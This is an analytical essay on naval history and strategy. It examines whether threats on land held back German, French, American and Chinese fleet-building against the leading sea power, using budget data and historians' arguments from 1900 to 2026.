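The estimate for 1911, about £24.5 million, adds shipbuilding to the navy's other costs. Brose puts shipbuilding at £11.4 million in 1913 and writes that it had fallen by 15 per cent after 1911, so it was about £13.4 million in 1911. Other costs, such as crews and coal, were £12.4 million in 1913 and about £6.3 million in 1904, if shipbuilding cost as much in 1904 as in Hansard's figure for 1903–04. Steady growth between those dates gives £11 million for 1911. The estimates for 1905–10 assume that naval spending grew at a constant rate, and the one for 1912 assumes that half the fall in shipbuilding had already happened. Any of these estimates could be wrong by about £2 million.

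The naval share was about a quarter at the start of the period, a third in 1911 and less than a quarter in 1913. Ross's range fits the years up to 1907 and the year 1913, but not 1908 to 1912. His figure of nearly 55 per cent of army spending is close to the 52 per cent implied by the estimate for 1911. He concludes that Germany was spending as much on its navy as on each of its two land fronts, but this was true only around 1911.

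His growth rates are also roughly right. On these figures, army spending grew by 42 per cent from 1904 to 1912 and naval spending by about 125 per cent.

The navy's share of German defence spending also depends on which budget figures are used. Skold finds that it averaged 18.4 per cent of official defence estimates from 1899 to 1914, but 27.2 per cent of actual spending from 1899 to 1913. German budgets listed new ships, and so most of the cost of expanding the fleet, as one-off items rather than running costs, which may explain some of the gap. In the ordinary imperial budget for 1905, running costs were 105 million marks for the navy and 596 million for the army, a naval share of 15 per cent. One-off items added 102 million marks for the navy and 88 million for the army, and raised the naval share to 23 per cent.

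Britain and Germany differed widely on any of these measures. By Brose's figures, the Royal Navy received 56 per cent of British military spending in 1904 and 63 per cent in 1913. In 1913 Germany spent £102 million on its army and navy and Britain spent £77 million, but Britain spent twice as much as Germany on its navy.

### Did the fleet starve the army?

From 1904 to 1911 German army spending rose by 28 per cent and naval spending more than doubled. But the army grew only from about 607,000 men to 613,000. Most of the extra army money went on new weapons and other costs.

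Ross thinks the fleet helped cause Germany's defeat in the First World War. He suggests that spending the price of one dreadnought on another division might have brought an early victory over France. Skold also thinks the divisions Germany lacked might have changed the result at the Marne, where the French and British stopped the German advance in September 1914.

Before 1911, cancelling battleships would not necessarily have produced more divisions, because the army might not have used the money to recruit more men. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) attributes the army's slow growth partly to naval priority and partly to the War Ministry's own reluctance. The ministry feared that a larger army would contain worse soldiers and be less reliable against unrest at home. *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)*, from German History in Documents and Images, adds that conservatives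 did not want socialist workers in the ranks or fewer aristocrats among the officers.

The army's reluctance to expand also made the fleet easier to afford. A government that felt in immediate danger on land would probably have overruled the War Ministry, as Germany's did in 1912 and 1913.

### The return to the army

Russia was weak after its defeat by Japan in 1905 and the revolution that followed. Stevenson describes Germany and Austria-Hungary as unusually secure between 1904 and 1908. The German navy grew rapidly in these years, as the distraction argument predicts, although earlier Navy Laws had already provided for its expansion.

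From 1909 a run of good harvests increased Russia's revenue, and its government spent much of the money on rearmament. In 1910 it reorganised the army to speed up mobilisation. Stevenson considers this the best candidate for the start of the pre-war land arms race.

Germany changed its priorities after the Agadir crisis of 1911. It had sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to pressure France, but the outcome disappointed Berlin and suggested that the fleet was of little use as a threat. In the winter of 1911–12 the government decided to put the army ahead of new dreadnoughts. The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed an army law in 1912. It passed a much larger one in 1913, after Serbia and its allies had defeated the Ottoman Empire in the Balkans and made Austria-Hungary less secure.

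The army bill of 1913 proposed 117,000 more privates, 15,000 more non-commissioned officers and 4,000 more officers. It was expected to cost 183 million marks (about £9 million) a year, plus a one-off 884 million marks (about £44 million). The one-off cost was nearly twice the naval budget for 1913.

According to Skold's figures, the navy received 66 per cent of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, but 8.8 per cent in 1912 and 1.8 per cent in 1913. Its total budget hardly fell, but its shipbuilding did. The fall in the naval share to 23 per cent exaggerates the lasting change, because much of the army's extra money in 1913 was for one-off costs.

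This is the best evidence from Germany that threats on land limited a rival fleet. Russia recovered, ministers worried more about a land war, and the new money went to soldiers. The evidence from France in the 1860s is less clear, because naval competition with Britain ended before Prussia became an urgent threat.

But Britain's response had already made the German programme look hopeless to many people. The *Dreadnought* had outclassed Britain's own older battleships, which gave Germany a chance to compete in a new type of ship. After 1908, however, Britain built enough of these ships to keep a favourable ratio. 1914-1918-Online connects this effort with the People's Budget of 1909, which introduced new taxes and led to a constitutional crisis. German critics pointed to Britain's greater financial strength and wanted to put the army first again.

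Germany had also failed to win political concessions with its fleet. In 1909 it offered to build more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused, because neutrality could have let Germany defeat France and Russia, and the talks ended without agreement in 1912.

According to Brose, Tirpitz feared in October 1913 that "the whole fleet policy" would be in vain because of Britain's lead and the shift of funds to the army. British shipbuilding had made success unlikely before 1912, and the Russian threat then made it much harder for Germany to increase its naval effort.

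### Why Germany could not pay for more

Germany was rich enough to pay for a larger fleet, but its central government had trouble raising the money. Brose explains that the imperial government could tax only consumption until 1913 and borrowed half the cost of its new dreadnoughts. The Social Democrats opposed these taxes, which fell most heavily on workers. Landowners blocked an inheritance tax. Britain, by contrast, could tax incomes and wealth nationally.

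Spending on the army and fleet added to Germany's national debt, which by Skold's calculation doubled from £113 million in 1898 to £225 million in 1914, though it was still only about 10 per cent of gross national product (GNP). Until 1913, Germany also spent a smaller share of its GNP on defence than Britain did. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes the historian's argument that Germany could and should have spent more, but that its tax system and domestic politics prevented it.

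These limits complicate the argument that rivalries on land distracted Germany from the naval race. Spending more on the army meant spending less on the navy only if the government could not raise more revenue. With a tax system like Britain's, Germany might have paid for both the army laws and more battleships. Germany needed more soldiers because of its enemies on land, but paying for them hurt the fleet so much because domestic politics limited how much revenue the government could raise.

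The limits on German defence spending were also looser in an emergency. It rose from 2.8 per cent of GNP in 1912 to 3.7 per cent in 1913, and the Reichstag agreed to tax wealth. The army's budget alone grew by £26 million. If that money had gone to the navy, Germany would have spent about £50 million on it, slightly more than Britain's £48.8 million. But the Reichstag voted the money because it feared a land war, and might not have done so for battleships. By May 1914 it would not pay for another army increase.

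A rougher calculation suggests what Germany might have spent on its fleet if it had had no strong neighbours. Suppose it had kept its total military budget but given the navy the same share as Britain did. In 1904 it would have spent about £26 million on its fleet, well below Britain's £36.8 million. In 1912 it would have spent about £48 million, almost exactly what Britain spent in 1913.

On this calculation, Britain's wealth would have kept it ahead in 1904 even if Germany had felt safe on land. By 1912, keeping a two-to-one advantage in naval spending over a Germany that felt safe on land would have cost Britain about another £48 million a year, or roughly 2 per cent of its GNP. Britain was spending a little over 3 per cent on defence, so it could have afforded the increase, but this would have been very expensive in peacetime. But a Germany without enemies might have lowered its taxes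 instead of building ships.

### The fleets in 1914

Brose's table for 1914–15 counts dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, a faster type of capital ship with less armour. It lists completed ships separately from those each country was building or had budgeted for.

| State | Completed | Building or budgeted |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34 | 3 |
| Germany | 22 | 4 |
| Austria-Hungary | 3 | 5 |
| Italy | 4 | 6 |
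| France | 4 | 12 |
| Russia | 0 | 4 |

Britain had 1.55 completed ships for every German one, and more than Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy combined. If those three allies had finished all their planned ships, they would have had 44 against Britain's 37. With France and Russia on its side, Britain could expect to lead 57 to 44.

Skold uses a different count of capital ships and puts the German total at 68 per cent of the British one in 1914. If he is right that Tirpitz needed about two thirds, Germany had reached that ratio by then, but France and Russia were no longer waiting to attack a weakened Britain. Germany had only 44 per cent of the British total in large warships of all kinds, up from 13 per cent when the race began.

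Brose thinks the German navy was better at gunnery, because it had better rangefinders and more practice hitting targets at long range while changing course. This could have made a battle closer than a ratio of 34 to 22 suggests.

Germany might also have improved its chances by sending ships overseas. In late 1913 two new dreadnoughts left for West Africa and South America. Their commander, Adolf von Trotha, claimed that in wartime his squadron would force Britain to send ten to fifteen ships from home waters to hunt for it. If even ten had been capital ships, the balance at home would have fallen to 24 British against 20 German. The British also worried about raiders, but the two dreadnoughts were home by mid-June 1914, before the war began.

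### Had British mastery ended?

Kennedy argued that sea power had become less important relative to land power, so his case for British decline does not require Germany to have overtaken Britain. In *Blind eye*, a hostile review of *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery*, Hough (1976) reports Kennedy's view that the odds against the German fleet in 1914 "were overwhelming". Kennedy also thought British admirals accepted that stopping Germany was mainly the army's job. On this view, the Royal Navy could stay ahead of every rival and still have less influence on a European war than it once had.

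Hough found the book full of errors and contradictions. He objected that Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet from August 1914, feared that the Germans might achieve parity. He also pointed out that British shipyards were losing dreadnought orders to German and American yards.

These points do little to support the case for British naval mastery. If Jellicoe's fear was justified, Britain was weaker in 1914 than Kennedy thought, and the lost orders are evidence of industrial decline. The ship counts suggest that Jellicoe was too pessimistic, though he had reason to be cautious because a single defeat at sea could have lost Britain the war.

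Hough's complaint about the blockade of Germany is more serious. He quotes Kennedy as calling its results subsidiary but its long-term consequences "very serious". Both could be true if the blockade worked slowly while armies did most of the fighting. Even so, a navy that could cut a great power off from overseas trade for years was still important.

Other historians think Britain won the naval race. The chapter titles in Seligmann, Nägler and Epkenhans's collection of documents describe Britain as "surpassing" the German challenge in 1908–11 and "defeating" it in 1912–14, and refer to the "decay" of German naval policy in those last years. Keith Neilson and John Ferris have also argued that historians exaggerate Britain's decline in the early twentieth century.

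The disagreement is partly about what counts as the end of naval mastery. Britain kept its lead over Germany but paid more to do so. Its naval spending rose by a third between 1904 and 1913, from £36.8 million to £48.8 million, and its advantage over Germany in naval spending fell from 3.4:1 to about 2:1. Britain could bear the expense, since the army's budget fell slightly and Skold finds that the country could still afford to reduce its debt.

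Britain's position outside home waters had changed more. In 1902 it allied with Japan, whose six modern battleships offset Russia's six in the Far East. After the agreement with France in 1904, Fisher began to bring battleships home from the Mediterranean and the Far East. Brose notes that he did this partly because of the German threat and partly to save money by retiring old ships.

By 1912 Britain was relying mainly on France in the Mediterranean. Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty, sent three battle cruisers there under political pressure. Even so, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy could have assembled 33 capital ships there in 1914, most of them older types, against 24 British and French ones. The three powers' admirals had jointly planned to defeat the French and British squadrons separately.

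On these numbers, Britain no longer had naval mastery in the Mediterranean, its route to the Suez Canal and India. The three allies were less likely to fight together than their plan implied. Austria-Hungary and Italy had spent years building battleships against each other, and Italy stayed neutral when war began. Still, British control of the route depended on French ships and on Italy's decision to stay neutral.

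In a war against Germany, British ships at both ends of the North Sea could keep most of the German fleet away from the oceans, so a lead in home waters also protected sea routes thousands of miles away. Skold's conclusion that Britain had shrunk from a world naval power to a regional one therefore goes too far for such a war. A lead in home waters would have been much less useful against Japan or the United States, whose fleets did not have to pass the British Isles to reach the open sea.

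## The United States and China: naval growth by powers with quieter land borders

By the 1890s the United States had no neighbour strong enough to invade it. It had beaten Mexico, conquered the Native American nations of the West and settled the Pacific coast, and its border with Canada was quiet. If the cost of large armies held back the French and German fleets, the American fleet should have been the easiest to enlarge.

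### Roosevelt's battleships

The United States ended the Civil War in 1865 with one of the largest fleets in the world, but let it decay for 25 years even though the country was safe on land. Ross dates the recovery to 1890, when Congress funded three battleships to defend the coast. In 1895 it funded two first-class battleships that could fight far out at sea. The navy commissioned 25 first-class battleships between 1900 and 1910, most of them during Theodore Roosevelt's presidency (1901–1909). By 1910 only Britain had more capital ships.

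Under Roosevelt the naval budget rose from $55 million to $140 million, or about £11 million to £29 million at the exchange rate of the time. Germany was spending roughly £20 million a year on its navy when he left office. During his presidency the American army's budget stagnated and the number of soldiers fell by 20 per cent. The navy had fewer than a fifth as many people as the army in 1900 and nearly three fifths as many in 1910.

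This is what the distraction argument predicts for a state with safe frontiers, but 1900 is an unusual starting year. The army was then fighting to hold the Philippines, which the United States had taken from Spain, and had about 100,000 men, compared with fewer than 30,000 before the war with Spain. Part of the later fall was therefore demobilisation after a colonial war, and the army was still much larger in 1910 than in 1897.

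The army's budget barely changed, so nearly all of the navy's extra $85 million was new money rather than funds taken from the army. Defence rose from 36.6 to 45.1 per cent of the federal budget between 1900 and 1910. Quiet borders helped because Congress could expand the navy without also having to expand the army.

Quiet land borders don't explain why Congress wanted a larger navy, and Ross finds no pressing reason for one. In 1890 the Naval Board, which advised on policy, accepted that no advanced power threatened the country. Foreign trade came to less than 10 per cent of national output in 1900, and foreign ships carried most of it. Ross attributes the programme to popular nationalism, especially after the victory over Spain in 1898, and to Roosevelt's love of warships. Roosevelt involved himself in details as small as the height of the smokestacks. In 1907 he sent the Atlantic fleet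 around the world, and he later acknowledged that he did this more to win support at home than to impress Japan.

Ross probably gives strategy too little weight. By 1904 the United States held Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines, and was starting to dig a canal across Panama. Trade with these places was small, but the United States needed ships to defend islands on the far side of the Pacific.

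Still, American naval policy depended heavily on enthusiasm. Congress authorised only one battleship a year in 1912 and 1913. By August 1914 the United States had ten dreadnoughts in service, fewer than Germany, which had a smaller economy and a hostile army on each side.

### Why Europe's navies left the Americas

Roosevelt also benefited from a lack of opposition. In 1895 Britain and Venezuela were disputing the border of British Guiana, and the United States demanded arbitration, citing the Monroe Doctrine, its policy since 1823 of opposing European interference in the Americas. Britain gave way. Ross attributes the concession to Britain's troubles elsewhere, which included German involvement with the Boers in southern Africa, Russian pressure towards India, and the growth of the French and Russian navies. Britain began to withdraw from the western Atlantic in 1902 and soon welcomed the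 American canal at Panama.

Germany was no better placed to resist. It had no naval bases in the Americas, faced France and Russia in Europe, and was starting an expensive naval race with Britain. When it blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts, it soon accepted American mediation. The blockade, in which British and Italian ships took part, began in December 1902, not in 1901 as Ross states.

The United States therefore needed only to outnumber the ships that Britain could spare, rather than build a fleet that could beat the whole Royal Navy. By Brose's count for 1904, Britain had 39 battleships against 63 French, Russian and German ones, so sending a squadron strong enough to face the Americans in the Caribbean would have left the Channel and the Mediterranean with too few ships.

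European rivalries had by then begun to work against British supremacy. France, Russia and Germany still maintained large armies against one another, but they were also building fleets that kept the Royal Navy in European waters. The Americans gained control of their own seas largely because Britain needed its battleships at home.

Britain might have given way even in a calmer Europe. It could not have defended Canada against a determined American invasion, and its dockyards were 3,000 miles from any likely battle. An American fleet in the Caribbean also threatened Britain much less than a German one in the North Sea. Ross's explanation accounts better for when and how easily Britain conceded than for why it conceded at all. In March 1912 Churchill told the Commons that the Admiralty was aiming for 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, a new standard that did not count American ships.

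### The Treaty of 1922

The First World War revived American interest in a large fleet. The British blockade interfered with American trade, German submarines sank American ships, and in 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Kennedy writes in his 2017 essay that before and during the war Britain outspent all its naval challengers except the United States. The exception must apply to the war years, because before 1914 Britain still spent more on its navy than the United States did.

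Britain ended the First World War with more ships than any other country, but it owed the American government over $4 billion. If both countries had finished the ships they were planning, Britain would have had to borrow or tax heavily to keep up with the United States, its main creditor.

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years. Under the old two-power standard, Britain would have needed 840,000 tons to equal the American and Japanese fleets combined, but the treaty allowed it only 63 per cent of that.

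Kennedy calls the result "a nominal equality" and says the Americans were glad to get out of the race. "Nominal" is fair, because Britain still had more overseas bases, a larger merchant fleet and more cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. For most of the 1920s Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed. The United States could have overtaken Britain and largely chose not to, much as it had neglected its fleet after 1865.

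Britain had nevertheless given up naval mastery, since the United States now had the right to an equal battle fleet. Britain lost its lead while its old European rivals were unusually weak at sea. German crews had scuttled their fleet in British waters in 1919, Russia was emerging from revolution and civil war, and France was keeping a large army to watch Germany. Rivalries on the continent could not protect Britain's lead against a state outside Europe.

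The United States equalled the British fleet without needing a great army in peacetime. This weakens the claim that British supremacy ended when one rival could pay for both a great army and a great fleet. Germany tried to do both and fell short. The United States raised about four million soldiers in the First World War, but it soon sent them home, and by 1922 its army had only about 150,000.

The outcome fits a broader version of the argument, in which a rich state with safe borders is the most dangerous naval competitor, but the effects of safety and wealth are hard to separate. In 1913 the American economy was about 2.3 times the size of Britain's. If both countries had spent the same fraction of their income on defence, with 60 per cent of it going to the navy in Britain and only 25 per cent in the United States (a typical German share), American naval spending would still have been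 96 per cent of Britain's (0.25 × 2.3 ÷ 0.6). Safe borders made naval equality much cheaper for the United States, but it was rich enough to come close even with an army on the German scale.

### Can a land power keep a great fleet?

Ross concludes from the American, French and German cases that leaders and voters often want great fleets for prestige, whatever their country's strategic needs. The United States could indulge this wish because its territory was safe. France under Napoleon III and Germany under Wilhelm II neglected their armies to pay for ships, and suffered disastrous defeats. He counts Russia around 1900, Japan in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s as further failures.

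Kennedy's argument that armies limit fleets by taking the money implies that an insecure state should have a small navy. Ross thinks such a state may build a large navy anyway and regret it later. Germany's fleet of 1912 is therefore hard to explain with Kennedy's argument but fits Ross's.

Ross's rule is also harder to disprove, because every insecure state that built a great fleet and later met disaster seems to confirm it, even if the fleet had little to do with the disaster. The Soviet Union, for example, did not collapse mainly because of its navy.

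Japan complicates the rule further, because it gave up the advantage of being an island by choosing to expand on land. It had no land frontier to defend until it conquered territory on the mainland. After it seized Manchuria in 1931, it had to guard a long border with the Soviet Union, and from 1937 it was fighting a huge land war in China. Paine describes this as abandoning a policy of trade that had made Japan prosperous.

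Ross (2009) applied his rule to China in *China's Naval Nationalism*. He predicted that the Chinese government would build a navy around an aircraft carrier, mainly to satisfy nationalist feeling and strengthen its own legitimacy. He expected this navy to be limited because "enduring challenges to Chinese territorial security" required a large army. He thought China would do better with access denial, which means using weapons such as submarines and missiles to keep an enemy's ships away without trying to control the sea.

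Michael Glosny and Phillip Saunders, two specialists on the Chinese military, challenged Ross the next year in an exchange of letters, *Correspondence* (2010). They agreed that threats on land had dominated most of Chinese history and held back the navy. But they argued that Ross had missed how much those threats had changed and how far China now depended on the world economy. They said China had practical reasons to want a limited ability to operate far from its coast, and they found "naval nationalism" an "underdeveloped and unconvincing" explanation.

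By 2018 Ross had come to agree with part of this. He wrote that none of China's fourteen neighbours could challenge its security on land. The Himalayas stood between China and India, whose economy was a fifth the size of China's. Russia's position in the Far East had weakened since the end of the Cold War, and in 2017 China's defence budget was three times Russia's. He compared the Chinese-Russian border to the one between the United States and Canada. He still believed that nationalism explained China's aircraft carriers.

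The revision is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. Some of Ross's evidence was new, such as the sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but most concerned trends under way since 1991, well before he called the threats enduring. If a scholar can wait until a fleet has grown to decide that the border was safe, the rule will fit any outcome. A fair test would have to measure the danger on land independently of naval growth, for example by counting troops stationed near each border.

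### How large is the Chinese navy?

China passed the United States in number of naval ships sometime between 2015 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025). China has also been building faster. It accounted for more than a third of all naval tonnage built worldwide in 2024 and 2025, according to figures compiled for the Euronaval trade show and reported in Ruitenberg's *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* (2026).

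At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Hung Cao, the acting US navy secretary, said the navy had 286 ships and needed 355. Nieberg and Roza (2026) quote him directly in *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are ‘because’ there aren’t enough ships*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports a figure of 400 ships for China from the same hearing in *美海軍代理部長：美國有286艘軍艦而中國有400艘* (2026). That figure is plausible because the Pentagon had forecast 395 by 2025.

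| Date | Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Ships (Congressional Research Service) | 216 | 292 | 0.74 |
| 2023 | Ships (Congressional Research Service) | 332 | 291 | 1.14 |
| 2024–25 | Tons of combat ships built (Ruitenberg) | 636,208 | 270,509 | 2.35 |
| November 2026 | Ships (Sputnik for China, Nieberg and Roza for the United States) | 400 | 286 | 1.40 |

The first two rows understate China's numbers because they count American support ships but not Chinese ones. But they also exaggerate its strength, because corvettes, which are small frigates, made up 43 per cent of the net increase between 2004 and 2023. The United States still has many more aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, cruisers and destroyers. The Congressional Research Service also lists Chinese weaknesses in hunting submarines and resupplying ships at sea, and a lack of recent combat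 experience.

China is working on the larger ships too. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights the Pentagon's estimate that China aims to have nine carriers by 2035, up from three at the time. Erickson and Christopher Sharman also studied internal Chinese speeches and documents. They conclude that neither Xi Jinping, China's leader, nor his admirals yet consider the navy world-class, according to an introduction Erickson posted in October 2025.

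These figures make Ross's 2009 forecast look too low. They support his later view that a state with secure land borders can afford a great fleet, though China's economic growth would have paid for many of the ships anyway. Ross puts Chinese defence spending at only about 2 per cent of national output. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States.

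Paine doubts that China could use its fleet freely in a war. The seas along its coast are narrow, shallow and full of islands, and its neighbours could close them with submarines, shore-based weapons and drones. Germany had a similar problem in the North Sea. If Paine is right, China's coastal geography may limit it more than enemies on land do.

Paine and Ross also disagree about how much China depends on trade. Paine thinks it depends even more on imports, especially energy and food, than Germany did in the world wars. Ross says that China gets about 90 per cent of its energy from domestic production or overland pipelines, and that exports have mattered less to its economy since 2006. His claim about energy is hard to accept, because China imports most of its oil, mostly by tanker. China therefore has a practical interest in protecting sea routes, as Glosny and Saunders argued.

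In his 2018 article, Ross also expected the United States to resist China much harder than Britain had resisted the United States. Britain had to bring its ships home to face European rivals, whereas the United States had no rival near its shores and, he thought, no great need to defend Europe. He did not allow for a war elsewhere. Cao acknowledged that the war with Iran was straining the navy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's pick for Navy secretary acknowledges the Iran war is straining military* (2026). Ships were averaging close to a year at sea instead of the intended seven months. Ships sent to that war cannot also be in the Pacific, so a leading naval power can suffer from active distraction too.

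### Chao's two conditions

Brian Chao of the US Naval War College puts less weight on borders and more on what governments do with their fleets. Chao (2025), in *Continental Powers and Naval Development*, argues that a continental power needs two things to succeed at sea. One is strategy coherence, meaning a fleet whose design suits the country's strategy. A government that wanted to protect merchant ships in the Indian Ocean but bought short-range torpedo boats would lack it. The other is threat diffusion, which means using the fleet in places or for purposes that alarm the leading navy as little as possible. China's patrols against pirates off Somalia, for example, alarm the United States much less than its exercises around Taiwan.

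In his earlier doctoral thesis, Chao paired threat diffusion with investment persistence, his term for steady support for the navy despite dangers on land. He treated distraction there as a pressure that a determined government can resist, whereas the condition in the book concerns whether the resulting ships are useful.

Persistent investment in a navy is hard to separate from safety on land. A government can more easily keep paying for ships when its neighbours are weak, so steady funding may result from secure borders. To show that determination mattered in its own right, Chao would need to compare two states with similar incomes and in similar danger on land, one of which kept paying for its navy while the other stopped.

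The German case suggests that threat diffusion is useful but hard to achieve. Tirpitz secured funding for his fleet for over a decade, but he stationed it across the North Sea from Britain and wanted the British to fear it. A fleet built to extract concessions from the leading naval power cannot also avoid alarming that power. Threat diffusion therefore suits a state that is content to have the second-strongest navy. The United States came close to achieving it around 1900 without much effort, because Britain was willing to leave American home waters.

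In a review also titled *Continental Powers and Naval Development*, Stocker (2026), who has written a competing book, complains that Chao never properly explains why land powers want navies. He says that strategy coherence gets little attention before the concluding chapter and that the older cases are thin, with a single page on France from 1914 to 2025. He thinks Chao is good on China but has little new to say about France, Germany or Russia.

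His complaint about motives is the most damaging. Judging whether a fleet suits a strategy requires separate evidence of the strategy, because if a historian infers it from the ships a government bought, every fleet will seem to fit. Chao's cases are also all continental powers. Without a state like the United States for comparison, the book can show how some land powers did better than others, but not how much their land borders hindered them.

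Chao describes China's navy as a "Fleet for All Seasons", which stays near home by default and goes farther when the government wants it to. This design is reasonably coherent for a country most concerned with Taiwan and the South China Sea. But it is poor threat diffusion, because those waters lie beside American allies and are where the US Navy most wants to keep control. By Chao's standard, China may build a strong fleet and still have trouble using it.

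### When land rivalries hold a navy back

Land rivalries help a leading sea power when its rival must meet threats both on land and at sea from one limited budget, and the leader does not face the threat on land. If any of these conditions is missing, the effect weakens or disappears.

A fast-growing military budget can pay for both an army and a navy. If a state spends £75 million on its army and £25 million on its navy, and its military budget grows by 7 per cent a year, it will have about £197 million to spend after ten years. Even if new dangers force it to raise army spending by a fifth, to £90 million, it will have £107 million for its navy, more than four times as much as before. China has been in roughly this position since the 1990s. Germany's economy was also growing before 1914, but its government could not tax it freely, so its budget remained tight.

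Threats on land draw money away from a navy only if the people who set the budget also see a threat at sea. The United States faced almost no danger on land after 1865, but until 1890 Congress saw little danger at sea either and spent the money on other things.

A leading naval power can be only partly exempt from the cost of land defence. Britain had a land frontier in India, but Indian taxpayers paid for most of the army that guarded it. If British taxpayers had paid instead, and the navy's share of British military spending had fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, Britain would have needed a military budget 50 per cent larger to keep the same fleet. A leading naval power can also give up part of its exemption by fighting a land war far from home, as Britain did in America in the 1770s.

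A sea power that sees these conditions weakening may try to restore them. The Diplomat's *US Strategists on the Advantages and Limits of Sea Power* (2022) lists three options from Grygiel's work. The sea power can establish itself in its rival's coastal regions, usually with allies, put pressure on the rival's land borders to distract it, or control inland seas. Putting pressure on China's land borders would be difficult if Ross is right about its neighbours, since India is the only strong one likely to cooperate and the mountains between India and China limit what either army can do.

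In 1919 the British geographer Halford Mackinder worried that Germany or Russia might gain control of most of Europe and Asia and have no enemies left on land. In that case, he asked, "Would not the other insular bases be outbuilt as regards ships"? In 1922 Britain accepted naval equality with the United States, a country of continental size that had secured its land borders before it built its fleet.
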